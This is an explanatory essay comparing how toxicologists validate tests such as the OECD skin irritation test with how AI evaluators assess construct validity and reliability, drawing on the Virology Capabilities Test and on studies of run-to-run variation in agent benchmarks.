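# Relevance and reliability in toxicology compared with construct validity in AI capability evaluations

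## What makes a toxicity test valid, and what does an AI capability evaluation try to show?

Toxicity tests measure whether a chemical harms living things. Regulators use the results to decide what warning a product must carry and, sometimes, whether anyone may sell it. An AI capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do when prompted well and given suitable tools. Developers and governments use the results to judge whether releasing the system would be dangerous. Both fields use results from artificial situations (a chemical on a patch of lab-grown skin, a virology quiz) to make decisions about real ones, and validation is the work of showing that this is reasonable.

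Much of toxicologists' written guidance on what makes a test valid comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that publishes standard methods for testing chemicals, called Test Guidelines. According to the OECD, its member countries have agreed since 1981 to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed a Test Guideline and a quality-assurance system called Good Laboratory Practice. Regulators can rely on another country's results only if the test gives the same answer when run by people who didn't develop it.

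### The skin irritation test

OECD's *In Vitro Skin Irritation* (2021), usually known as Test Guideline 439, describes a way to test whether a chemical irritates skin, meaning that it causes damage that later heals. Regulators traditionally tested this on laboratory animals. They want to know whether the chemical belongs in the "irritant" class of the United Nations system for labelling chemicals or needs no such label.

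The test uses reconstructed human epidermis instead of an animal. A supplier makes this tissue by growing human skin cells into a layered sheet with a working outer barrier, much like the top of real skin. A technician spreads the chemical over at least three tissues, waits between 15 and 60 minutes depending on the make of tissue, and washes it off. The tissues then sit in fresh medium for 42 hours, so that lightly affected cells can recover and real damage can show. The technician then adds a dye called MTT, which living cells convert into a blue compound. After three hours, the technician extracts the compound and measures how much light it absorbs, since more blue means more living cells. The result is expressed as a percentage of the reading from tissues that received only water or a salt solution. The technician also treats some tissues with a detergent that should damage them, to check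 that the batch responds.

Irritated skin reddens and swells because its blood vessels widen and leak. The lab-grown tissue used in the test has no blood vessels, so the test measures the initial cell damage, and the regulator infers whether redness and swelling would follow.

This example introduces most of toxicology's vocabulary. The test method is the whole measuring procedure, from the tissue to the hazard classification. The test item is what is being tested, here the chemical, whereas psychologists use "item" for a single question in a test. The protocol is the set of written instructions that every laboratory must follow. The prediction model, which is unrelated to AI models, is the rule, fixed in advance, that turns the reading into a hazard class. In this test, the rule is a cutoff at 50% of cells alive.

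Toxicologists also have to show that the rule gives the right answers, so they test it on reference chemicals, whose effects they already know from other evidence. The validation study behind the skin test used 58 chemicals. To check whether different laboratories get the same results, they run a ring trial, in which several laboratories test the same coded samples with the same protocol. The codes keep the technicians from knowing which samples are expected to be irritants.

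### Relevance, reliability and a stated purpose

Toxicologists use the definitions in the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), or Guidance Document 34. A new test method has to be both reliable and relevant. Reliability is the extent to which results repeat over time, within and between laboratories, when everyone uses the same standardised protocol. Relevance covers the relationship between the test and the effect in the species of concern, and whether the test is meaningful and useful for a defined purpose, with its limits identified. The document summarises relevance as the extent to which the method "correctly measures or predicts the (biological) effect of interest". Relevance also includes regulatory need, so a test that measures its effect perfectly but doesn't help anyone make a decision would fall short.

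The same document gives eight principles for validating a test, developed from a workshop in Solna, Sweden, in 1996. In brief:

1. There is a stated rationale, covering the scientific basis and the regulatory need.
2. The developers describe how the thing they measure relates to the effect of interest, through a known mechanism or at least a correlation.
3. A detailed protocol exists, including the criteria for judging the data.
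4. The developers show how much results vary within and between laboratories.
5. They demonstrate the test's performance on reference chemicals typical of those it will meet in use, with enough of them under code to exclude bias.
6. They compare its results with existing toxicity data and with what is known from the species of concern.
7. Ideally, the supporting data come from work done under Good Laboratory Practice.
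8. All the supporting data are open to expert review.

OECD leaves room for judgement about how far each principle applies, and that depends on what the test is for. A quick screen that only decides which chemicals to examine first needs less assurance than a test that settles the matter. "Valid" is therefore always short for "valid for a specific purpose". Kandárová and Letašiová (2011), in *Alternative methods in toxicology*, call a test validated when people have adequately determined its performance, advantages and limitations for such a purpose, and their table of accepted methods has a good example. In 2007 the scientific committee of the European validation centre endorsed two skin irritation tests. For one of them, EpiDerm, it accepted only the positive results. A chemical that killed enough EpiDerm cells counted as an irritant, while one that spared them had not yet shown anything.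 The committee endorsed a modified EpiDerm protocol in 2008 without that restriction, and the modified version entered the OECD guideline in 2010. (Both authors worked for the company that makes EpiDerm.)

A validated test also has an applicability domain, the range of items it has been shown to work on. The skin test can be used on solids, liquids and waxes, but no validation study has yet covered gases or aerosols. Agrochemical formulations also turned out to be outside the domain. OECD cites a comparison with animal results for 65 formulations, in which the skin test was 54% accurate and identified only 44% of the irritants. Every method admitted to the guideline had to reach at least 75% accuracy and identify at least 80% of irritants. The protocol and cutoff were presumably no worse than before, but the formulations were unlike the items on which the developers had checked the test.

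A second company that grows a similar tissue can build on the existing validation. Performance standards specify the essential components its test must share with the validated one, the minimum set of reference chemicals it must be tested on, and the accuracy and reliability it must reach on them.

The OECD roughly estimates that validating one method costs €200,000 to €500,000 in laboratory expenses, excluding staff costs, and it can take a couple of years or more. Academic researchers mostly stay away because repeating the same experiment in several laboratories does little for their careers. The OECD acknowledges that its guidelines rest largely on older methods that regulators accepted after long use, without formal validation by present criteria. *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a session in the 2026 congress programme of the European Society of Toxicology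 In Vitro, gives 2027 as the expected date for the new version of the validation guidance, with clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation.

### The virology quiz

The AI example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of written questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, especially working out why an experiment has failed. It comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio, which used the test in April 2026 to assess a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, describes 322 questions on fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge, some with images. They cover methods with dual-use potential, which serve medicine but could also help someone make a weapon, and leave out overtly hazardous material. The July 2026 version has only 279 questions, 107 of which need no image, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical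 Report* (2026), which covers an AI model that anyone can download.

In the format that Reflection AI used, each question comes with four to ten statements. The model scores a point if it selects all the correct statements and none of the others, and nothing otherwise. The final score is the percentage of questions that earn a point. Blind guessing rarely earns one, because four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. Human experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only questions, while Beam, the Reflection model, scored 52%. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 version also scored 52.0%, but on the earlier and larger set with its images, so the matching scores are not evidence that the two models have equal knowledge of virology.

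In an AI capability evaluation, the test method is the entire evaluation and the test item is an AI system. The evaluator can reach the model only through a test setup, which consists of the prompts, tools, software and computing budget around it. Reflection AI asked each question in a single turn without tools, set every model to its highest available reasoning effort, capped the output at 65,536 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and ran the whole test three times. Small details of a setup can affect the score. Reflection AI's instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder, a dollar sign followed by a word, which models were meant to replace with the letters of the statements they chose. Some models kept the dollar sign in front of their letters. The scoring software would have treated these clear answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed the sign before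 scoring.

A capability evaluation usually tries to find the best performance a model can reach, since a malicious user might reach it too. Getting the model to perform at that level is called elicitation. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how this was done for a programming model that Meta released for anyone to download. The team tried a range of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of the user's question, and reported the highest performance it saw in each area. On the text-only biology and chemistry questions, the model did best with no system prompt. The team did not retrain the model to remove its safety training, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The reported results are therefore the best the team found using the methods it chose to try.

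Meta also ran common benchmarks on three other downloadable models to check that its own testing setup was not lowering scores. A reference model is an AI model that evaluators keep unchanged for this kind of check and for calibration. It is the closest equivalent in AI evaluation to a reference chemical in toxicology.

### From a score to a statement about danger

The VCT is meant to help show whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, but a high score is far from showing that it would. According to Reflection AI, the test does not directly assess whether a model is willing to give harmful help, whether the work would succeed in a laboratory, or whether the model makes its user any better at it. Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts and tied for third among 13 downloadable models. Reflection AI, which also drew on several other tests, still rated Beam's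 biological weapons risk "Limited", because that rating depends on whether the model increases the threat beyond what comparable downloadable models already do. Meta used similar reasoning for a model with a much lower score. The model got 23.8% on the VCT, against 22.0% for experts, and seemed unlikely to add to the risk because it did no better than the downloadable models it was compared with. SecureBio did not give a rating. After its tests and about 22 hours of conversation between the models and three specialists, it concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a serious biosecurity concern.

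These judgements are sensible enough, but the VCT includes no guidance on how to make them and has no counterpart to the skin test's 50% line. SecureBio is aware of this gap. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's recent work as an effort to move beyond asking whether a model knows biology and to ask whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. One way to study the second question is an uplift study, an experiment that compares people doing the same task with and without an AI system.

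AI evaluators tend to discuss these problems in terms borrowed from psychology. A construct is a property, such as reasoning ability or practical skill in virology, that people can't observe directly and must infer from test results.

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the named construct. If a model did well on the VCT by picking up on how question writers tend to phrase true statements, its score would be a poor measure of virology skill.

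Content validity is how well a test's tasks cover the construct. The text-only VCT drops the 172 of 279 questions that involve images, so it leaves out the visual part of laboratory work.

Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with or predict a separately measured outcome. For the VCT, a suitable outcome might be how much a model's help improves people's results in the laboratory.

The term is used more loosely in practice. Meta lists "construct validity" among the limitations of its biology tests, but under that heading it mainly says that the tests do not cover every capability that could matter, which is a point about their content.

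Governments have begun to look for common ground on AI evaluations through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports what the network's members agreed on after meeting in San Diego in 2025. They agreed that evaluators should decide an evaluation's purpose before building it, report enough for others to repeat it, state their uncertainty, and decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. Most of these principles would be familiar to a toxicologist. The members left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the capability leads to harm, and they had not settled on best practice for testing whole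 AI systems rather than models alone. Their list includes no reference items or ring trial, and it does not say what would make an evaluation good enough for a regulator to act on. Toxicologists and AI evaluators both have to justify acting on a test result, but so far only toxicologists have an agreed procedure for doing so.

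## Is relevance in toxicology the same thing as construct validity?

Relevance and construct validity overlap but are not the same. Both concern whether a test result means what its users take it to mean. Relevance also covers matters that psychologists usually treat separately, such as whether the test is useful to regulators. Toxicologists can also call a test relevant without knowing why it works, whereas claiming construct validity means claiming that the score reflects a particular thing.

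### The four parts of relevance

A toxicologist who calls a test relevant is making four claims: that its readings are scientifically linked to the effect of interest, that its results agree well enough with reference data (predictive capacity), that its applicability domain is known, and that regulators can use it. *International harmonization of test method validation* (Harrill, 2025) divides relevance in almost the same way, but counts predictive capacity as part of a test's regulatory application. Harrill works on toxicology at the US Environmental Protection Agency and is helping to lead the revision of Guidance Document 34.

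The scientific link can be mechanistic, meaning that toxicologists know the biological steps between the reading and the effect, or correlative, meaning only that the two tend to rise and fall together. The OECD allows either but prefers tests with biological relevance to the effect. The skin test has a mechanistic link, since cell damage is an early step towards redness and swelling. If the tissue also changed colour whenever a chemical was an irritant, for reasons nobody understood, that reading could qualify too, but it would be riskier to rely on. A correlation found in 58 chemicals gives little reason to expect the same from a new kind of chemical, while a known mechanism at least helps toxicologists guess where the test will fail.

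Relevance is easier to establish when the measured effect is close to the one that matters. It is easiest in ecotoxicology, where researchers can often test the species they want to protect. For example, they can expose water fleas to a chemical to see whether it stops them from reproducing. The OECD regards such measurements as relevant in themselves, so validation mainly requires showing that laboratories can get consistent results.

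Predictive capacity is the part of relevance that toxicologists can most easily quantify, and they sometimes talk as if it were the whole. For example, the OECD's example of how to submit a new test, borrowed from a US committee, has a section headed "Test Method Relevance (Accuracy)", though in the same document's glossary accuracy is only "one aspect of relevance".

The glossary is right, partly because accuracy figures depend on which chemicals are tested. Suppose a test correctly identifies 80% of irritants and 70% of harmless chemicals. Among 50 irritants and 50 harmless chemicals, it flags 40 irritants and 15 harmless ones, so 73% of its warnings are correct. Among 10 irritants and 90 harmless chemicals, it flags 8 irritants and 27 harmless ones, so 23% of its warnings are correct. These figures are invented, but the OECD makes the same general point. The test is no worse in the second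 case, but a regulator might find it much less useful.

The idea of an applicability domain came from scientists who use computer models to predict toxicity from a chemical's structure. These models typically work for only a few classes of chemical, so the modellers specified which ones. Developers of laboratory tests adopted the idea later, according to *The role of validation in establishing the scientific credibility of predictive toxicology* (Patterson, Whelan and Worth, 2021). A domain can cover a range of responses as well as chemicals, as when the European committee accepted only EpiDerm's positive results.

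Usefulness is partly a matter of economics. Before regulators accept a new test, the OECD wants them to consider whether its data are at least as useful as those from existing tests, whether it is cost-effective, and whether anyone is likely to use it. In the OECD's slightly confusing terminology, a test is "validated" but not "valid" if it has gone through all its validation studies but performs too poorly for its proposed purpose.

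### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists have disagreed about validity for decades, so an AI evaluator who claims construct validity could mean several different things. The term comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what people should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then tried to explain the idea properly in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

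"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" starts with the kinds of validity that psychologists already knew. Criterion validity is enough for an employer who uses a block test only because it predicts something else the employer cares about. To establish content validity, a psychologist has to define a universe of possible questions and sample it systematically. Construct validity is needed when no outcome or universe of questions is "accepted as entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured".

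The main example in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anyone can use that correlation to predict sweaty palms without explaining what the test measures. But if a psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it might measure academic ambition instead. The psychologist then needs other evidence. In the example, the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with students' vocational aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety predicts this pattern.

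Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws around a construct a nomological network. These laws connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts. If they don't, either the test or the theory may be wrong. Psychologists who use a construct also have to accept much the same network. If one takes aggressiveness to mean attacking people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the second but not the first.

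Samuel Messick (1989, 1995) made construct validity a much broader idea. Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Messick treated it as one overall judgement of whether people are justified in the conclusions they draw from a score, and that this judgement included the ethical consequences of using the score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Measurement to Meaning* of how consequences might matter for AI. If developers put too much weight on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they may neglect other skills that reasoning requires. For Messick, this would bear on the validity of the test even if it measured mathematical ability perfectly.

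Michael Kane refined this approach into an argument that leads from a score to its interpretation and use, with evidence for each assumption. For the virology quiz, an evaluator might infer from a high score that the model is skilled at fixing failed experiments, then that it can give useful help to a person in a laboratory, and finally that releasing it makes an attack more likely. The evaluator could have strong evidence for the first inference and almost none for the last.

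In 2004 Denny Borsboom and two co-authors proposed a simpler and stricter account of validity. For a test to be valid, the attribute it measures has to exist, and differences in the attribute have to cause differences in the score. A thermometer easily meets both conditions. The skin test more or less meets them too, because chemicals differ in their power to damage skin cells and those differences cause the differences in the reading. It is harder to say what the corresponding attribute would be in an AI model that does well on a reasoning test.

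### How the terms line up

In 2025 Microsoft published case studies of how people test and govern risky technologies in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals and aviation, to see what AI evaluators could learn from them. Patterson and colleagues compared several validation frameworks within toxicology, using seven "credibility factors" taken from work on engineering simulations. Neither matches the parts of relevance with the psychologists' kinds of validity. The table below is an inference from the OECD's and the psychologists' definitions.

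| Part of relevance | Construct validity | Content validity | Criterion validity | Closest other idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific link between reading and effect | Good fit if the mechanism is known | **Poor fit:** most tests have one main reading and no sample of tasks | Good fit if the link is only a correlation | Borsboom's causal account |
| Predictive capacity | Partial fit: one type of evidence among several | **Poor fit** | Good fit | None needed |
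| Applicability domain | Partial fit: a score may mean something different for a new kind of test item | **Poor fit,** despite a resemblance | Partial fit: accuracy figures hold only inside the domain | External validity |
| Usefulness for a regulatory purpose | **Poor fit,** except on Messick's account | **Poor fit** | Partial fit: the outcome has to matter to someone | Kane's argument from score to use |

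Content validity is the worst match. The OECD wants reference chemicals to represent the substances that people will test, whereas the questions in an AI evaluation represent the parts of an ability. A reference chemical is more like an AI model whose ability evaluators already know. Toxicologists come closer to content validity when they assemble a test battery, a group of tests that each measure a different component of a complicated effect. They can then ask whether the battery leaves anything out, much as evaluators can ask whether a virology quiz leaves out the visual side of laboratory work.

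The applicability domain fits badly with construct validity for a related reason. It concerns the range of test items, which correspond to the people who take a test in psychology. Salaudeen and colleagues put this under external validity, which is whether results carry over to other settings, and they list validation on a narrow or unrepresentative population as one of the risks. An AI evaluator would ask which models the evaluation has worked on so far, and whether the next model is similar enough to those.

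Predictive capacity fits well, but its name is misleading. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "predictive validity" when the outcome comes some time after the test, and "concurrent validity" when one test is proposed as a substitute for another. The skin test is a substitute for an animal test, so its validators mostly studied something like concurrent validity. AI evaluators do the same when they check one benchmark against another. In both fields, the new test may agree with the old one because both are wrong about the same cases.

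### Is criterion validity enough for toxicologists?

A sceptic could say that toxicologists have little use for constructs. The "irritant" class that the skin test predicts is a legal category with defined boundaries, and if the test puts chemicals in the right class often enough, nobody needs a theory of what irritancy is. AI evaluators have no such category for "dangerous capability", which has no agreed scale or threshold. If the sceptic is right, toxicologists have been solving an easier problem, and AI evaluators can learn less from them than the shared vocabulary suggests.

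The sceptic is largely right about skin irritation. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, criterion validity depends on people accepting a set of operations as an adequate definition of what they want to measure. Regulators have accepted such a definition for skin irritation, but not for every kind of harm.

Developmental neurotoxicity, meaning harm to the developing nervous system, is the clearest exception. Patterson and colleagues report that animal data are scarce and come from rodent methods that don't capture all the relevant human mechanisms. Those methods also miss toxic effects that cell tests can pick up. Validators therefore can't really demonstrate the predictive capacity of the cell tests, and Patterson and colleagues say this isn't considered necessary. The case for the tests rests mainly on their mechanistic relevance to human biology and on a thorough description of how each one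 behaves. Scientists have devised 15 criteria for judging whether such a test is ready for use, and have used them to sort 17 tests into four levels of readiness.

Other toxicologists have reached similar conclusions about harms that are hard to observe. *International STakeholder NETwork (ISTNET)*, a plan for developmental neurotoxicity testing, points out that the aim is to predict what happens to humans, not animals, and that the "true" result is difficult to define for some complex effects. *The Human Toxome Project* adds that usually too few substances have human data for a meaningful correlation. Both recommend mechanistic validation, in which researchers try to show that a particular biological mechanism causes the harm. Hartung, Hoffmann and Stephens (2013), in *Food for thought... Mechanistic validation*, suggest adapting the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge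 whether a correlation is causal, but acknowledge that causes are hard to establish in a system as complex as the body.

When adequate reference data don't exist, the OECD asks developers to assess a test's relevance with whatever information is available, and it prefers periodic review of the test's status.

Cronbach and Meehl describe how a test can become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then turned out to give more regular results than touch, physicists developed a theory that explained why, and people stopped using touch to check them. Something similar may be happening in toxicology, where developers first judged cell tests by how well they agreed with animal tests. For developmental neurotoxicity, the animal data now look like the weaker evidence.

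Toxicologists can also claim less about what a test shows. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* describes tests for chemicals that interfere with hormones. Validators initially checked some of these tests only for reliability, not for whether they predict harm in a living animal. Those tests show whether a chemical can act on a hormone pathway in cells.

So the difference the sceptic points to is more between kinds of harm than between the two fields. AI evaluators are still worse off, because for dangerous capabilities they have neither an accepted criterion nor an accepted mechanism. A mechanism here would be an account of how a model's help leads to an attack, and the government network that met in San Diego has not agreed that evaluations should start from one. Evaluators also don't seem to share a nomological network in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. Reflection AI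 based its risk rating on whether its model added to the threat from comparable models, while SecureBio was concerned about how much help a model could give to experts, so they could draw opposite conclusions about risk from the same quiz score.

A criterion for AI does not require a complete theory. The boundary between an irritant and a non-irritant is partly a convention, and governments could adopt a convention for AI too, perhaps based on the results of uplift studies. As with other conventions, evaluators could predict the agreed criterion accurately and still miss what people were worried about.

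### Claims about criteria and claims about constructs

Salaudeen and colleagues offer AI evaluators a way to work out which kind of problem they have, starting with the claim that someone wants to make from a score. The claim may be about a criterion, which is directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, or about a construct, which is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. A system that solves Olympiad problems can probably solve the textbook questions too. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much larger leap.

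The evidence evaluators need depends on how far their claim goes beyond what they measured. If the claim is only about what they measured, they mainly need to show that the questions cover the subject and that the results hold in other settings. The ecotoxicologist with the water fleas is in roughly this position. If the claim is about another measurable outcome, they need criterion validity. If the claim is about a construct, they need to show that scores agree with other measures of the same ability, that scores don't track unrelated abilities, and that the parts of the test relate to each other as expected from the theory.

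Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which is decent evidence that a high score reflects the ability to answer specialised questions of this type. It is weaker evidence that a model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, and weaker still for general reasoning beyond present human specialisms. The virology quiz allows a similar series of claims. The claim that Beam can answer questions like those in the quiz is about a criterion, which Reflection AI has measured directly. The claim that Beam has practical skill in virology is about a construct. The claim that Beam would help someone make a weapon needs evidence about people as well as the model.

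Under this approach, an imperfect evaluation can still support a modest claim. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the education researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who objected to Messick's grouping of every kind of validity under one heading. If Olympiad scores reliably predict scores on college algebra, people can use them for that purpose even if they disagree about what the Olympiad measures. The OECD accepts correlative links for much the same reason. But many of the claims that AI developers care about concern constructs, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI researchers still lack an explicit nomological network to support them.

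Freiesleben thinks researchers should build such networks before they write benchmarks. The argument is mostly by elimination. Borsboom's account requires the attribute to exist inside the model, but it is unclear what that would mean for reasoning or morality in a language model. Researchers who study models' internals have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or recalling where Paris is. Messick and Kane avoid this difficulty, but in Freiesleben's view they help little in deciding what the construct is. A network helps with that decision without requiring anyone to settle what exists inside the model.

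Researchers would first write down how the ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of how human mental abilities relate to one another. The researchers would then build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for reasoning, and see whether scores across many models show the pattern the theory predicts. For example, the theory links reasoning to working memory, so if a model does extremely well on one and very badly on the other, as some studies suggest happens, either the benchmarks or the theory must be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

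A theory of human abilities may not apply to language models at all. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may turn out differently, but would still start from the human one, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense. The network approach is also more practical for language models than for people, because a model can take as many tests as researchers care to run, whereas it is hard to get the same people to sit dozens. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use networks to quantify construct validity, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

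For dangerous capabilities, Freiesleben's proposal is probably only part of what evaluators need. They have no established theory of weapons-related skill to draw on, as they do for reasoning. Freiesleben also concedes that the network account would benefit from the ideas of Messick and Kane when the legal or ethical implications of scores are considered. Evaluations that inform decisions about releasing a model already have such implications. A network could help establish that a score reflects skill in virology, but evaluators would still need the kind of argument Kane describes to justify a decision based on that skill.

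### What regulators ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary 2025 code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, uses another set of terms. Its third appendix says that evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility is close to what toxicologists call reliability. Internal validity, in its usual sense, means that the evaluators' conclusions are sound for the conditions they tested. External validity covers some of what toxicologists mean by predictive capacity and applicability domain. The appendix does not list construct validity, and evaluators could meet all three criteria fairly well while mislabelling what they measured. For example, a careful, repeatable quiz whose results carry over to other quizzes may still be little evidence of practical skill.

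The name can have legal effects. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of high-risk models face many more obligations. They warn that the classification may become meaningless if the benchmarks don't capture the risk.

Toxicologists are also rethinking how to assess relevance. *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* (Kovatch, 2024) lists "define assessment of relevance beyond accuracy" among the top priorities for the revision due in 2027. The revisers also want to settle how and when developers should establish relevance. Harrill describes draft templates for judging whether a test is ready for validation. The templates cover the test's mechanism and regulatory use as well as its predictive capacity.

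The revised guidance will also cover defined approaches. ESTIV explains in its congress programme that these use a fixed rule to combine results from several tests or computer models. Harrill says that when a test is only one part of such a combination, toxicologists should assess regulatory application, including predictive capacity, for the whole combination. AI developers also use several tests to judge a model's risk, but Reflection AI and Meta reached their conclusions by weighing the results, without a fixed rule whose accuracy anyone could check.

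*Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* recommends deciding whether a test is scientifically relevant before starting a ring trial. Otherwise, several laboratories may spend a lot of money showing that an irrelevant test is reproducible.

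## Does an AI evaluation give the same result when it is run again?

An AI evaluation usually doesn't give exactly the same result when it is run again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks without changing anything between runs. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, here for editing and running code. The researchers tested three models, each in two test setups and at two settings for randomness. In each of the twelve combinations, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run, so some of those improvements are probably due to chance.

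A toxicologist would want to know whether variation between repeated runs comes from the test method or the test item. It nearly always comes from the method when the item is a chemical, but often comes from both when the item is an AI agent. People use "reliability" to mean the consistency of either the method or the agent.

### Three meanings of reliability

Toxicologists use "reliability" to mean that a test gives repeatable results under the same protocol. Psychologists usually use it to mean the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested rather than from error.

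The share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between models depends on how much the models differ, as well as on how noisy the evaluation is. Suppose that repeated runs of an evaluation scatter around a model's true average with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the true averages of the models tested have a standard deviation of 10 points, real differences account for about 89% of the variance in scores. If the true averages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, that share falls to 50%, even though the evaluation is no noisier.

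The psychologists' figure also depends on whether people want a ranking or an absolute score. A model that adds five points to every score doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which items pass a fixed cutoff. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) analysed the scores that several companies' AI models gave to the same material. On average, only 34.4% of the variation came from differences in the material. The rest came from some models scoring higher than others overall and from disagreements over particular items.

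AI researchers often use "reliability" to mean the consistency of an agent's own behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times. This inconsistency need not be a fault in the test, since customers would run into it too.

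A chemical stays much the same from one run to the next, so if the skin test gives a different reading, toxicologists suspect the tissue, the technician or the equipment, and treat the difference as noise. An AI evaluator who averages out such differences may hide the fact that the agent itself is inconsistent. This matters when two agents each solve 60% of their tasks, but one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably, because a company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails. An evaluation with enough tasks can still give an erratic agent nearly the same overall score each time, just as a long series of coin tosses reliably comes out near 50% heads.

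It takes a fair number of runs to distinguish an agent that fails the same way every time from one whose results vary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes an expense reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which *SaaS-Bench* interprets as a fixed way of failing. That may be right, but a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice on the same task and then 0.70.

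A dangerous capability is still a risk if the model shows it only some of the time, because a malicious user can try again. In one of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% is the relevant figure for misuse, at least for tasks where the user can recognise a success. A company that wants to leave the agent unattended should look at the 15.5%.

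### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be identical every time.

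An AI evaluation can give a different result when it is run again, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can slightly change the result of a long sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this affects models that many people use at once. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software divides up the arithmetic. The output can therefore depend on other people's use of the service at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference is enough to change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

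The same problem arises when evaluators use different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The results varied even though the models always output the most probable token. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed most of the variation.

For agents, setting the temperature to zero may not make results more repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the settings the models' developers recommend. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and ended in different approaches to the task. Temperature zero can also lower the score. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended setting but 20.4% at zero, a drop of about a third. The standard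 deviation was 1.0 points at both settings, so the lower score came with no gain in repeatability.

Other variation comes from the evaluator's choices. Evaluators choose some tasks out of many possible ones, and they word the instructions in one of many reasonable ways. They often have another AI model grade the answers, and it may grade the same answer differently on another day or give scores that are too high every time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that using more tasks, wordings and repeats averages out the variation from each, but no number of repeats will average out the effect of a scoring method. Evaluators have to try several scoring methods, or report how much the score depends on the one they used.

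The table sorts these sources of variation by whether repetition helps and whether the variation belongs to the AI system. The last column is a judgement that depends on what the evaluator considers the test item.

| Source of variation | Do more runs on the same tasks reduce it? | Does it belong to the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | Yes, at the temperature people will use |
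| Numerical differences in serving | Yes, if the runs cover the conditions that vary | Only if the test item is the whole service and not just the model |
| Choice of tasks | No | No |
| Wording of instructions | No | Partly, since some systems are more sensitive to wording than others |
| Automated grading | Random slips yes, consistent bias no | No |

### The variance of a score

Suppose an evaluator runs a system K times on each of n tasks and averages all the results. If the tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the variance of that average is

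**T/n + R/(nK)**

T is the variance in the system's success rate between tasks. R is the variance between runs on the same task, averaged over the tasks. For a task that the system solves with probability p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for a single run per task (K = 1). Averaging K independent runs of a task divides its run variance by K but doesn't change the variance between tasks, so K appears only in the second term.

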